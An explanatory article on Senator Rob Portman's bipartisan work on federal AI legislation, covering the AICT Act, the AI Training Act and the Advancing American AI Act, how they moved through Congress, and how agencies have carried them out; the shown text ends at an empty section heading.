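# Rob Portman and Bipartisan AI Legislation in the US Senate

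## Portman's Senate roles and how the AI bills passed

Rob Portman, a Republican from Ohio, served in the US Senate from January 2011 to January 2023. In his last four years there, he worked with two Democrats, Martin Heinrich of New Mexico and Gary Peters of Michigan, on bills about the federal government's use of artificial intelligence (AI). The bills covered how agencies recruit people who understand AI, how they buy and test it, and what they disclose about it. They placed duties mainly on agencies, not on the companies that build AI. Portman worked with Heinrich on the Artificial Intelligence Capabilities and Transparency Act of 2021 (AICT Act), which covered recruiting, prototyping and outside testing. He worked with Peters on the AI Training Act, which became law by itself in October 2022, and the Advancing American AI Act, which became law two months later as part of the annual defense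 bill.

### From budget director to ranking member

Both of the laws he worked on with Peters give new tasks to the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that issues management rules to federal agencies. Portman had once run OMB, after serving in the House of Representatives and as US Trade Representative. President George W. Bush nominated him as director on April 18, 2006. The Senate confirmed him on May 26 and he took the oath three days later, according to the White House's *Appointee Directory*. He left on August 3, 2007. In his farewell release, OMB's *OMB Director Rob Portman Statement on Congressman Jim Nussle's Nomination* (2007), he thanked two Senate committees for approving his successor, including the Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs (the Homeland Security Committee), which oversees domestic security and how federal agencies are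 run.

In February 2021 Portman became the ranking member of that committee, its most senior member from the minority party, and he kept the post until he left the Senate. Peters was chairman. A ranking member directs the minority's staff, speaks for the party at hearings and negotiates the text of bills with the chair. Like any senator, he can introduce bills and propose amendments. Only the chair can call a hearing or put a bill on the agenda for a committee vote, and a ranking member cannot order his party colleagues to vote with him.

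In most Congresses the majority party has more seats on each committee, so a chair can pass a bill over the ranking member's objection. But during Portman's two years as ranking member, the Homeland Security Committee had seven members from each party. Runoff elections in Georgia in January 2021 had left the Senate split 50 to 50, with Vice President Kamala Harris's tie-breaking vote giving the Democrats a nominal majority. On February 3 the Senate adopted a power-sharing resolution, S. Res. 27, which gave the parties equal numbers on every committee.

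*The Senate Powersharing Agreement of the 117th Congress (S.Res. 27)* (Rybicki, 2021), a Congressional Research Service analysis, explains how the agreement worked in practice. A tied vote fails, so seven Republicans voting together could hold a bill in committee. Senate rules also require a majority of a committee to be present when it votes to send a bill to the full Senate. Peters's committee had fourteen members, so he needed eight present, and only seven were from his party. The resolution also split committee budgets and office space equally, apart from an allowance for administration, and the Republican leader told the Senate he expected each chair and ranking member to work out the details.

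None of this amounted to a veto. After a tie, either party's leader could move to take the bill away from the committee, a motion the Senate would debate for at most four hours and decide by simple majority. A senator could also reintroduce the same text as a new bill and place it directly on the Senate's calendar. The obstacle came later, on the floor, where ending debate on legislation takes three-fifths of the Senate. With 50 seats, the Democrats needed ten Republicans, and Rybicki judged the chances of a bill with no minority support in committee to be "arguably low". Portman's agreement therefore mattered more on the floor than in committee, where Peters could break a tie with the vote of any one Republican.

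Portman and Peters worked together on much more than AI. On the Senate floor on April 29, 2021, they discussed a Portman bill to protect federally funded research from China (Congressional Record, 2021). Portman said he looked forward to passing it with Peters "along with other important measures before our committee", and Peters committed to "work closely together" on it.

### The caucus, the commission and the laws of 2020

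Portman's interest in AI predates his post as ranking member. On March 12, 2019, Heinrich announced a Senate AI Caucus at a meeting of a Senate Armed Services subcommittee (Office of Senator Martin Heinrich, *Heinrich Announces Launch Of Artificial Intelligence Caucus In The U.S. Senate*, 2019). He and Portman led the caucus, an informal group of members with a shared interest. A caucus can arrange briefings, recruit allies and help draft bills, but it cannot report or pass them. According to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, one of the main aims was to connect members and their staff with AI experts in companies, universities and the executive branch. MeriTalk listed four other founding members: Peters, the Democrat Brian Schatz and the Republicans Cory Gardner and Joni Ernst. Portman told reporters that AI was "a mix of promise and pitfall".

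The caucus had eight members by January 2021, when Nextgov's *New Session Sparks New Priorities for Senate AI Caucus* (2021) reported on its first two years. Portman said eight of the caucus's bills had become law in 2020 alone. A Senate aide said Portman had helped write eleven AI measures since the caucus's launch, and that the 2020 bills had taken "hundreds of hours" of work.

By its own count, the caucus has had 15 bills enacted since 2019, according to the Office of Senator Martin Heinrich's *Artificial Intelligence Caucus* page. These bills did not each become a separate act of Congress. The page names five of them, all of which became law at the end of 2020 as parts of two very large statutes. Four were included in the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the yearly defense policy law, for fiscal 2021. The fifth was included in that winter's omnibus, which combined government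 funding with COVID-19 relief. The count also doesn't separate the caucus's share of the work from that of others. The same aide told Nextgov that caucus members had spent many months working on one of the five bills with the House Science Committee.

That bill, the AI Initiative Act, shows how senators can use the annual defense bill to pass other legislation. Heinrich, Portman and Schatz proposed a coordinated national strategy for AI and $2.2 billion of federal spending over five years. In 2019 they filed the full text as an amendment to the fiscal 2020 NDAA, as the Office of Senator Martin Heinrich announced in *Heinrich Files Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act as Amendment to Defense Bill*. It did not become law that year, but a version did a year later in the fiscal 2021 NDAA, after Congress overrode President Trump's veto. That NDAA also created a National AI Initiative Office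 in the White House and a task force to plan shared computing power for researchers.

The AI in Government Act, which went into the omnibus, is more like the bills Portman and Peters later wrote. It required OMB to issue guidance to agencies on their use of AI and set up an AI Center of Excellence at the General Services Administration, which handles much of the government's purchasing. The caucus describes it as the first bill to set rules for the government's use of AI.

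Many of the ideas in these bills came from the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), which Congress had created to advise it on AI and national security. The commission released interim recommendations before delivering its final report in March 2021. Its proposals on training soldiers became the AI for the Armed Forces Act, another of the caucus's five, and its call for a national research cloud contributed to the computing task force. In the final report, the commission also warned that civilian agencies that relied entirely on contractors for digital expertise would lose the ability to judge what they were buying. The Homeland Security Committee quoted that passage a few months later to justify the AI Training Act.

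### The AI Training Act: a bill on its own

Peters introduced the AI Training Act, S. 2551, on July 29, 2021, with Portman as cosponsor. It directs OMB to provide AI training for the civilian federal employees who buy and manage technology. The Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee approved it six days later, on August 4. The committee's report, *Artificial Intelligence Training for the Acquisition Workforce Act* (2021), records a single voice vote on a group of bills, so there is no tally of who was for and against. Thirteen of the fourteen members were present; Rand Paul of Kentucky was absent.

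The committee filed that report on October 5, which put the bill on the Senate's calendar. The report came with a Congressional Budget Office estimate that the bill would require five full-time staff and cost about $9 million through 2026. The budget office also found that the bill imposed no mandates on states or private companies. The bill contained little for anyone to oppose.

On December 17 Schatz asked the Senate for unanimous consent to take up the bill, replace its text with a new version from Peters and pass it. One objection would have been enough to stop the bill under this procedure, but nobody objected. The entire proceeding, including the full text of the bill, takes up a single page of the Congressional Record (2021), under *Artificial Intelligence Training for the Acquisition Workforce Act*.

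The House was slower. It received the bill on December 20 and held it "at the desk" for just over nine months, which means that the bill waited for floor time without going to a committee. On September 28, 2022, the New York Democrat Carolyn Maloney moved to suspend the rules, a shortcut for bills with broad support. This procedure limits debate to forty minutes, rules out floor amendments and requires a two-thirds majority. The bill passed the next day by 393 votes to 29, with 282 needed, according to FastDemocracy's *AI Training Act* page, which logs each action on the bill. President Biden signed it on October 17, and it became Public Law 117-207.

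### The Advancing American AI Act: a passenger in the defense bill

Peters introduced the Advancing American AI Act, S. 1353, on April 22, 2021, three months before the training bill. It covers agencies' AI contracts, public inventories of how they use AI, and pilot projects. Portman was not an original cosponsor. That day's list of new bills, in the Congressional Record's *Executive and Other Communications* (2021), shows both men on bills about protective equipment and significant security incidents, but only Peters on S. 1353. A Republican seems to have joined him later, since BillTrack50 shows two sponsors and LegiScan's *Advancing American AI Act* page classes the bill as bipartisan. That was most probably Portman, given what he did with the text the following year, though the date he signed on is uncertain.

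The committee approved S. 1353 with a rewritten text on May 12, 2021, less than three weeks after Peters introduced it. LegiScan's history then shows no further action for nineteen months, until the committee filed its written report on December 19, 2022. S. 1353 never had a floor vote in either chamber.

Its sponsors, Portman and Peters, had already submitted the text as an amendment to the fiscal 2023 NDAA in October 2022, as reported in Defense One's *AI Tops Proposed Tech Amendments for the 2023 NDAA*. The negotiators kept it in the final bill, H.R. 7776, which Biden signed on December 23, four days after the committee filed its report. LegiScan lists S. 1353 as having died in the Senate, while Congress Docket's *Advancing American AI Act* page marks it as incorporated into another law. Both are correct, because the bill expired with that Congress after its provisions were already in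 force.

### What each route gained and cost

The training bill took fourteen and a half months from introduction to signature and the Advancing American AI Act took twenty, but standalone bills are not necessarily faster. The training bill spent most of that time waiting for a place on the House schedule. If the House had not acted before the Congress ended in January 2023, the bill would have died and its sponsors would have had to start again. Congress has passed an NDAA every year for about six decades, so a senator who misses one can try again with the next, as happened with the AI Initiative Act.

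This reliability is why so many AI provisions end up in the defense bill. The aide who spoke to Nextgov called the pattern partly a "symptom of gridlock", and added that many of the bills had a national security component, so people thought they fit in the defense bill. Gridlock better explains why the Advancing American AI Act was included, since most of that act concerns civilian agencies.

The training bill got very little scrutiny, although a separate bill should in principle get more. It received a voice vote on a batch of bills, a few moments on the Senate floor and forty minutes in the House. But the House did hold a recorded vote on AI training alone. Members who voted for the fiscal 2023 NDAA were voting on military pay, weapons and many other things, so their votes don't show what they thought of AI inventories.

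The two routes also suit different kinds of bill. Unanimous consent works for a small, cheap bill that all hundred senators can accept, so sponsors who hope to use it have good reason to write their bills that way. The NDAA can carry broader provisions even if one senator objects, but their sponsors depend on the people who assemble the final defense bill, who may shorten an amendment or leave it out.

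The main drawback of the defense route was low visibility. The AI Training Act has its own public law number and is easy to look up by name, while the Advancing American AI Act takes up a few pages of an enormous statute. Even the specialist press had trouble with it. Defense One reported that the Portman and Peters amendment would establish AI data libraries, but that description fits a different proposal, the Advancing American AI Innovation Act. Portman had introduced that bill, which proposed a Defense Department pilot program, with the Nevada Democrat Jacky Rosen, according to the Office of Senator Jacky Rosen's *Rosen, Portman Introduce Bipartisan Legislation to Strengthen America's Artificial Intelligence Capabilities*.

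## The AICT Act: recruiting, prototyping and outside testing

Heinrich introduced the AICT Act, S. 1705, on May 19, 2021, with Portman as cosponsor. It deals mainly with the military, the intelligence agencies and the FBI, while the two bills Portman worked on with Peters deal mainly with civilian agencies. Most of it came from the NSCAI's final report, published two months earlier. According to Nextgov's *Senate Bills Aim to Grow Federal Tech-Ready Workforce* (2021), a legislative aide told reporters in May that the text might go into that year's NDAA. Parts of it did, but not the most ambitious part, on outside testing.

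### Recruiters, a prototyping fund and a plan

The *Artificial Intelligence Capabilities and Transparency Act of 2021* would have created three chief digital recruiting officers, one each for the Defense Department, the intelligence agencies and the Energy Department. Each would have had to be in place within 270 days. The officers would identify the technical skills their agencies lacked and recruit at universities, conferences and career fairs. They would also help personnel offices use direct-hire authority, which lets an agency skip parts of the usual competitive process. The intelligence and energy officers could offer recruitment and referral bonuses, a power the bill did not list for the Defense Department officer.

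The fiscal 2020 NDAA had already allowed the defense secretary to appoint a "Chief Digital Engineering Recruitment and Management Officer", as the Defense Innovation Board, which advises the Pentagon, explained in a report on the role. The AICT Act would have required a similar appointment and guaranteed the officer staff and resources.

The bill also proposed a pilot fund to turn AI prototypes into tools for military use. The Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, then the Pentagon's main AI office, would manage the fund and transfer money to the military services for projects it selected. Tools that several services could use together had priority. The defense committees in Congress would receive a notice of every transfer, with its purpose and the estimated cost of finishing the project. The bill authorized $50 million, but Congress would still have had to provide the money in an appropriations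 act. The fund would close two years after the bill became law, which left little time to take a system from prototype to regular service.

The bill's third proposal for the Pentagon was a plan, due within a year, for a "modern digital ecosystem", meaning the shared computing, data and software that staff need to build, test and update AI applications. The plan had to include a common technical design, a governance structure and a review of information technology policies that might slow the work. These included the rules on "authorities to operate", the security approvals a system needs before it can run on a government network.

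### Research on safety and ethics

The National Science Foundation started a program of national AI research institutes in 2020. The AICT Act called for two new themes in that program, AI safety and AI ethics. It did so only in a "sense of Congress", a nonbinding statement of opinion, although Nextgov reported that the bill would direct the foundation to create such institutes.

The bill defines AI safety and AI ethics. AI safety "includes technical efforts to improve artificial intelligence systems" to reduce their "adverse and unintentional effects". AI ethics includes the quantitative analysis of how AI systems affect individuals and society, such as whether they are fair or might discriminate. Both definitions favor work that engineers and statisticians can do. A study of whether the police should use face recognition at all fits neither definition very well, though the word "includes"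 leaves some room for it. The safety definition also seems to focus more on accidents than on deliberate misuse.

Heinrich and Portman had made the same request in a letter to the foundation's director, Sethuraman Panchanathan, before they introduced the bill. In the letter (Office of Senator Martin Heinrich, *Heinrich, Portman Urge National Science Foundation To Prioritize Safety And Ethics*), they defined safety a little more broadly, as technical efforts to make AI systems less dangerous. Their stated aim was that "our AI systems must do what we want them to do". They accepted that the foundation already considered safety and ethics in all its AI themes, but argued that separate themes would lead researchers to pursue the two subjects "for their own ends" and not merely as good practice in some other project.

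In May 2023 the foundation announced an institute on trustworthy AI, led by the University of Maryland. The institute's subject overlaps with the senators' request, but the timing alone does not show that their letter had any influence.

### Outside testing, step by step

Section 7 of the bill would have brought outside testers into the Defense Department, the intelligence agencies and the FBI. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency that develops technical standards, would have had 540 days to set up an accreditation program. NIST would have decided which organizations were competent to judge how an agency's AI affects people's privacy, civil rights and civil liberties, and kept a list of them. It would not have tested the systems itself.

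The FBI might, for example, want to buy software that compares a photo of an unknown suspect with millions of driver's license photos. The FBI's privacy and civil liberties officer would already have written criteria for which systems need testing, and these might cover any system that identifies people by their faces. The FBI director would have to adopt the criteria and send the software to an accredited tester.

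The tester would install the software in a test facility and sign an agreement allowing the tester to receive confidential data from the FBI and others. The tester might then measure how often the software matches the wrong person, and whether it makes more mistakes with some racial groups than with others. The bill let testers choose their measures, but required the measures to be relevant to the agency's mission and legal powers.

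If the software passed, the FBI would have to submit it for a second assessment before buying or using it. This assessment would measure how well the software performs, using the AI risk management framework that the fiscal 2021 NDAA required NIST to write. The FBI's privacy officer would report the test results to Congress at least once a year.

### Weak points in the design

Each agency would have decided which of its systems needed testing. The FBI's privacy officer, for example, could have limited the criteria to systems that act without human review, which would have exempted the face-matching software if an agent checked each match. The bill set no minimum criteria, gave agencies no deadline for writing their own, and did not require anyone outside the agency to approve them.

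There are reasons to let each agency's privacy officer write the criteria for outside testing. Privacy officers can see classified systems that NIST staff may know nothing about, and a single rule for every agency could have sent harmless office software to the testers. The agency head also had to adopt whatever criteria the officer wrote, so officials keen to buy a product could not simply rewrite them. But the officer still works for the agency and could legally write narrow criteria to avoid a fight.

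The bill was also vague about what would happen if a system failed an assessment. It set no pass mark, had no procedure for fixing and retesting a system, and did not require an agency to switch off a failed system that was already in use. It did not explicitly ban an agency from buying a system that failed the first assessment, though a lawyer could argue that it implied a ban, because the agency had to submit a system for the second assessment after it passed the first and before buying it. The bill did not require the agency to act on the result of the second assessment, or even to wait for it before buying.

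Congress might have supplied the missing pressure, since a bad result in a yearly report could lead to hearings or a funding cut. But either would usually come after the purchase, and the bill did not require agencies to publish the reports.

The bill required testers to be competent to judge effects on "United States persons", a term that excluded members of the armed forces and Defense Department employees. The program would therefore have been poorly suited to testing software that the Pentagon used to screen its own staff.

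Within the Energy Department, the testing in Section 7 would have covered only the intelligence staff, who count as part of the intelligence community. The section does not name the department, but the sponsors' announcement, *Heinrich, Portman Announce Bipartisan Artificial Intelligence Bills*, from Senator Martin Heinrich's office, wrongly lists it among the agencies covered, and Nextgov repeated the error.

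### What became law in the fiscal 2022 defense bill

The Senate sent S. 1705 to its Armed Services Committee on the day Heinrich introduced it. ProPublica's *AICT Act of 2021* page shows no major action after that, and the bill died in committee. On December 27, 2021, seven months after S. 1705 was introduced, President Biden signed a defense bill with provisions that closely resembled two of its proposals.

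Section 909 created the Pentagon's chief digital recruiting officer. The law, reproduced as *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2022, Section 909* in ETO AGORA, a database of AI legislation, kept the 270-day deadline and most of the duties but dropped the separate recruiting office that the officer would have run. The officer would report to the department's chief human capital officer, who had to make sure the new post did not conflict with other recruitment programs. Section 909 also limited the job to civilian recruits, added bonuses and required a yearly briefing to Congress.

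Section 1531 required the infrastructure plan, and ETO AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2022, Section 1531* shows that Congress made the proposal more detailed. A working group from at least ten parts of the department had to write the plan within a year. The group also had to build basic working versions of the proposed systems and add up the money and staff needed to carry out seven existing strategies and initiatives, on subjects such as data, cloud computing and software. The defense secretary had to assemble data sets in areas including logistics, health care and budgeting. The final text omits the AICT Act's review of policies that might get in the way.

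In *Senator Heinrich FY22 NDAA Provisions*, Heinrich's office described all this as a "modified version" of the AICT Act. That describes the content fairly, but House members also had a strong claim to the provisions. Jim Langevin, a Rhode Island Democrat, and Elise Stefanik, a New York Republican, had created the NSCAI in 2018. In a statement archived by Vote Smart, they announced that the House Armed Services Committee had adopted 11 of their amendments based on the commission's work, including one for a chief digital recruiting officer. The House Armed Services Committee (2021) also listed a Langevin amendment requiring a plan for a "modern, robust digital ecosystem". In August, Filemon Vela, a Texas Democrat, had introduced the *Digital Defense Leadership Act* (2021), whose sections on recruiting, the prototyping fund and the digital plan match the AICT Act almost word for word.

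According to the negotiators' explanation of the final bill in the Congressional Record (2021), section 909 came from the House version, and the Senate version had no similar provision. Heinrich and Portman had introduced their text first, but the most likely reason for the overlap is that everyone was working from the NSCAI's recommendations.

Heinrich's list of what the fiscal 2022 law took from his bill does not include the fund, the other two recruiting officers or accredited testing, though he had every reason to claim them if they were there. *Summary of AI Provisions from the National Defense Authorization Act 2022* (2022), by Stanford University's AI institute, does not mention them either, but this is weaker evidence because it also omits section 909. Provisions left out of one defense bill can still be included in a later one, as happened with the AI Initiative Act a year earlier.

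Accredited testing was the hardest of these proposals to fit into a defense bill because it gave work to a civilian standards agency and put conditions on what the FBI could buy. Vela's bill, which copied much else, also left it out.

House and Senate negotiators added a sunset to the recruiting requirement in section 909, and the requirement expired on September 30, 2025. The sunset covers only the officer's appointment and duties. The yearly briefing has no end date, so on paper it is still required, even though the provision for the officer who was supposed to give it has expired.

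Congress had meanwhile returned to the older post from the fiscal 2020 law. ETO AGORA's *FY2025 NDAA, Section 221* shows that Congress required the defense secretary to appoint a Chief Digital Engineering Recruitment and Management Officer by April 30, 2025, for a term ending in September 2030. This did not renew section 909, and that officer's job is more about defining the department's AI workforce, recording who belongs to it and setting qualifications than about finding recruits. It is less clear whether Congress has since revived section 909 itself.

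### The AI for the Military Act

Portman and Heinrich introduced a shorter companion bill, S. 1776, on May 20, 2021. LegiScan's *Artificial Intelligence for the Military Act of 2021* (2021) records that it, too, died in the Armed Services Committee. The bill would have added data skills and the basics of AI to junior officers' training, and reserved some military posts for officers qualified in emerging technologies. Generals, admirals and senior civilians would have taken a short course on new technology. A fifth of them would have had to pass in its first year and another tenth each year after that, until the share reached 80 percent in the seventh year.

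Section 228 of the fiscal 2022 NDAA adopted the idea of a course for senior leaders but dropped the yearly targets. It gave the department two years to set up "executive education activities" and made them compulsory for these leaders within five years. Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, had introduced the *Emerging Technologies Professional Military Education Act of 2021* that September, and the section's wording is much closer to that bill than to S. 1776. The negotiators chose the Senate's version over a House proposal that covered only civilians.

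Section 1118, which became law, requires the government's personnel agency to create or update job categories for software and data specialists. Heinrich's office also credited S. 1776 with this rule, but it does not appear in the draft of S. 1776. Vela's bill has a very similar rule.

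## The AI Training Act and the Advancing American AI Act in operation

Unlike most of the AICT Act, both bills that Portman worked on with Peters became law. Civilian agencies have been carrying them out since 2023.

### Who can take the training, and what it covers

The AI Training Act covers employees of civilian agencies who manage programs, buy goods and services, handle logistics, estimate costs, or plan, develop and test systems. An agency head can add anyone else. OMB, working with the General Services Administration (GSA), had until October 17, 2023, to offer a program, and must offer one at least once a year after that. The law's text lists six topics:

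- the science behind AI and how it works
- basic concepts about the technology in AI systems
- ways AI can benefit the government
- the risks, including discrimination and threats to privacy
- ways to reduce those risks, including how to identify reliable and safe AI
- future trends, including those that affect national security and innovation

OMB must update the program at least every two years. It must also have a way to measure how many covered employees take part and to collect their feedback. The law does not require employees to attend, and it does not stop agencies from letting untrained staff buy AI. It excludes the Defense Department and the National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains the country's nuclear weapons. The law expires on October 17, 2032.

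The law provided no money, so Congress would have to separately appropriate the estimated $9 million for 2021 to 2026. That estimate, in the Homeland Security Committee's report, assumed $2 million a year for five staff and technology.

### The courses so far

GSA ran the first program with Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI from September 18 to 28, 2023, three weeks before the legal deadline. According to the announcement on the CIO Council's *AI Training* page, the program was open to all federal employees and would include technical material because the AI Training Act required it.

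The 2024 program was larger. According to GSA's *Empowering responsible AI* (2024), more than 14,000 people from nearly 200 government organizations registered for the program, and its 21 sessions received an average satisfaction rating of 92 percent. Universities including Stanford, Princeton and George Washington taught three tracks, for buyers, leaders and technical staff. Federal buyers could watch recordings of the 2023 sessions as part of their continuing education, and GSA planned to let agencies load the 2024 recordings into their own training systems.

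These figures show that many government employees wanted to learn about AI, but not how many of the law's intended students took part, because GSA opened registration to everyone and some people who register for online classes never attend. GSA's account also doesn't measure whether trained staff buy AI any better, and no audit seems to have tested this.

The closest evidence comes from *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026), an audit by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal agencies for Congress. Officials at all five audited agencies said they had trouble getting access to data scientists, software engineers and other experts. One team at the Department of Veterans Affairs struggled to write criteria for choosing between vendors. A few hours of classes might help a contracting officer ask better questions, but would not make up for limited access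 to experts.

The public program had changed by 2026. In June GSA held a four-hour online symposium on generative AI with its acquisition training staff. In July it began a free nine-week course on AI agents, described in GSA's *Mastering Agentic AI Systems*, for people who can read technical material at the level of a software engineer, which rules out most contracting officers. In October GSA's *Events and training* page listed one upcoming event, a hackathon. By then GSA had renamed the group behind the training the Super Intelligence Community of Practice.

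Staff can still sign in to watch old recordings, which may be enough to meet the yearly duty because the law allows OMB to "otherwise provide" training. But if the 2024 series was the last full revision, the next two-year update was due in autumn 2026, and none of these events looks like that update.

### How the GOOD AI Act became a rule on contracts

The contract rules in the Advancing American AI Act began in the Government Ownership and Oversight of Data in Artificial Intelligence (GOOD AI) Act, which Portman and Peters introduced in 2021 after reports that AI companies working for law enforcement agencies had misused the data they collected. For example, a contractor that scans travelers' faces for the government might keep the images and sell them unless its contract forbids this.

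The bill required OMB to set up an "Artificial Intelligence Hygiene Working Group" of federal experts. According to the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee's *Portman, Peters Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Protect Americans' Privacy*, the group would find ways for contracts to protect data, AI systems and civil liberties. Contracts would also make clear that the government was the "ultimate owner" of the information.

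Section 7224(d) of the Advancing American AI Act follows this plan closely and even keeps the word "hygiene" in its heading. It gave OMB until December 23, 2023, to consult a working group and develop a means of ensuring that AI contracts:

- follow OMB's general guidance on AI
- address privacy, civil rights and civil liberties
- address who owns the data a contractor handles, and how to keep it secure
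- include ways to protect training data and algorithms from misuse and tampering

OMB must update these arrangements at least every two years and brief Congress on them. The *Advancing American Artificial Intelligence Act* (2022) is weaker on ownership than the sponsors' announcement. It requires contracts to "address" ownership but doesn't require the government to be the owner, so a contract that gave a vendor rights to some data could still comply.

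### The rest of the act

Section 7224 also lists what OMB must consider when it writes the guidance required by the AI in Government Act, including the NSCAI's recommended practices, the principles in a 2020 executive order by President Trump, and advice from other agencies, academics, companies and civil liberties experts. OMB doesn't have to follow any of it. The Department of Homeland Security had 180 days to issue its own policies on buying and using AI, covering privacy, civil rights and security. Its inspector general also had 180 days to identify the training the office's staff needed to audit AI.

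Section 7225 requires agencies to inventory their current and planned AI use cases. Agencies share these inventories with each other and publish them, except for information they need to protect.

Section 7226 requires four pilot projects that link data from separate systems. At least one must deal with supply chains, such as by predicting demand for medical supplies, and at least one must come from a second group of uses that includes finding fraud. Each agency must evaluate the risks and write a plan to reduce them. The plan must consider what happens if the system doesn't work as designed, its training data are poor or somebody tampers with it. OMB had to start the pilots by December 2023 and have all four fully working by December 2025.

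Section 7227 raised the limit on contracts under an existing program for buying innovative commercial products from $10 million to $25 million and extended the program to 2027. A new use of an old technology counts as innovative. Section 7228 exempts the intelligence agencies from the whole act.

### Duties that OMB added

OMB has added a good deal to what the act requires, and its additions are easy to mistake for parts of the law. Chief AI officers, for example, come from executive policy under President Biden, not the statute. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) notes that President Trump's OMB kept them even after he revoked Biden's main order on AI.

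OMB's current memo on using AI, M-25-21 of April 2025, also sets minimum safeguards for "high-impact" AI, meaning AI that is the main basis for decisions that seriously affect people. Agencies must apply the safeguards or stop using the system, unless their chief AI officer grants a public waiver, according to *Trump Administration Revamps Guidance on Federal Use and Procurement of AI*. A later OMB memo requires AI vendors to explain how they trained their models and reduced the risks, as GovCIO Media's *White House Releases New Guidance Expanding Federal AI Oversight* reported.

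| Duty | Source | End date |
|---|---|---|
| AI training for civilian buyers | AI Training Act | October 17, 2032 |
| Protections in AI contracts | Section 7224(d) | December 23, 2027 |
| AI use case inventories | Section 7225 and a 2020 executive order | About February 2028 under the act; none under the order |
| Four pilots with risk plans | Section 7226 | December 23, 2027 |
| Higher limit for innovative products | Section 7227 | 2027 |
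| Chief AI officers; safeguards for high-impact AI | OMB memo M-25-21 | None, but OMB can withdraw them |
| Documentation from AI vendors | Later OMB memo | Two years after issue, unless OMB extends it |

After Portman left the Senate, Peters tried to make some of the executive policies permanent. His PREPARED for AI Act, introduced in 2024 with the North Carolina Republican Thom Tillis, would have made chief AI officers and detailed contract terms legal requirements. The Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee's *Promoting Responsible Evaluation and Procurement to Advance Readiness for Enterprise-wide Deployment* (2024) records a vote of 8 to 3 in favor, with every Republican present voting against the bill. It did not become law.

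### Buying a fraud-detection system

Suppose a civilian agency pays grants to families after disasters and wants software that flags claims likely to be fraudulent. The AI Training Act covers the program manager, the contracting officer and the person who estimates the cost. If they took the training, they should know to ask what data the vendor used. Software trained on past investigations may flag the kinds of people investigators chose to investigate, whether or not those people commit more fraud. But the agency can buy the software even if none of the three took the training.

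The contract should then settle who owns the claims data and the software's risk scores, and how the vendor will prevent tampering. OMB's memo on buying AI, M-25-22, also bars the vendor from training its other products on nonpublic claims data without the agency's consent. No law requires the agency to send the software to an accredited outside tester.

If the agency instead got fraud detection as one feature of a widely used accounting program, most of these rules might not apply, because the act's definition of an AI system excludes common commercial products with embedded AI. M-25-22 has a similar exception, as Thomson Reuters' *OMB issues first Trump 2.0-era requirements* (2025) explains.

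The agency should list the software in its inventory at the planning stage. It must also decide whether the use is high-impact. If a risk score alone can stop a payment, the use is almost certainly high-impact. If a caseworker checks each flagged claim first, the agency could argue that the caseworker's judgment is the principal basis for the decision, and skip the safeguards. The act itself would require a risk plan only if the system were one of OMB's four pilots, and it doesn't require the agency to tell a family that software flagged their claim.

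### Contract terms in practice

In December 2023, the month of the deadline for contract protections, GAO found that OMB still had not issued the general AI guidance that those contracts were supposed to follow. The timeline in GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) shows that OMB issued its memo on responsible buying in September 2024. M-25-22 replaced that memo seven months later.

The new memo, *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (Vought, 2025), cites the Advancing American AI Act as one of its foundations. It directs agencies to write contract terms on data, intellectual property, privacy and the risk of dependence on one vendor. It applies to contracts that agencies put out for bids on or after September 30, 2025.

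An OMB memo binds agencies, but companies have to follow only their contracts and the regulations. GSA took a step toward standard wording in October 2026 with an AI clause for new contracts. Will (2026) reported in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* that GSA issued the clause as a "deviation", a change to the usual contract rules that an agency can make before formal rulemaking. Robles (2026) reported in *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules* that the clause would take effect on October 19 and included changes industry groups had asked for. The clause came almost three years after the act's deadline, and it is too early to know how well it works.

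GAO's 2026 audit of 13 AI purchases at four agencies shows why such terms matter. The Federal Emergency Management Agency had bought a system that assesses disaster damage, but could not share the results with other federal and state agencies because it had not obtained the necessary data rights. For another system, the agency saved time by using an existing contract, but then could not require the vendor to test the product after the award. The audited contracts dated from 2018 to February 2025, so they provide little evidence of whether M-25-22 works. GAO also found that none of the four agencies systematically collected lessons from its AI purchases, which makes it likely that others will repeat these mistakes. All four agreed to start collecting them.

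### What the inventories show

The latest consolidated inventory, which OMB published on April 14, 2026, lists 3,611 uses of AI in 2025. FedScoop, a news site on government technology, reports 2,133 uses in 2024 and roughly 700 in 2023, which makes the 2025 total a 69 percent rise over 2024. Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026) reports a 105 percent rise because it uses a lower 2024 figure of 1,757, probably from an earlier version of that year's inventory. About half of the 2025 uses were in operation or in a pilot.

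Some of the growth came from better reporting. NASA's reported uses rose from 18 to 425, mainly because it began including research projects, a spokeswoman said in FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*. Without NASA, the total would still have risen by about 1,000. Agencies have also adopted generative AI quickly. According to GAO's *Generative AI Use and Management at Federal Agencies* (2025), generative uses at 11 agencies rose from 32 in 2023 to 282 in 2024.

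Agencies labeled 445 AI uses as high-impact in 2025, and Brookings found that more than 85 percent of those already deployed lacked some of the required information about risks. These omissions break OMB's rules but not the Advancing American AI Act, which requires only a list of uses and doesn't say what each entry must contain. Agencies that left out the information may still have done the tests.

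Agencies have some freedom over the high-impact label. They removed it from 32 uses that had carried the equivalent label in 2024, including nine law enforcement uses at the Justice Department. In more than half of these cases, they did so because the AI was not the "principal basis" for a decision. Valerie Wirtschafter of Brookings told FedScoop that this test was "extremely narrow". Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on Biden's AI policies, argued that it would be easier to ask whether AI is part of the decision at all. However, her test would also cover many systems that play only a small part.

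Agencies have been slow to fix problems that auditors found. In 2023, GAO found incomplete and inaccurate AI inventories and made 35 recommendations to 19 agencies. By July 2025, the agencies had carried out four of them. In September 2026, the Small Business Administration's inspector general told the agency to improve how it classifies high-impact uses and to set up an AI governance board (Bracken, 2026, *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game*).

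### The missing pilots

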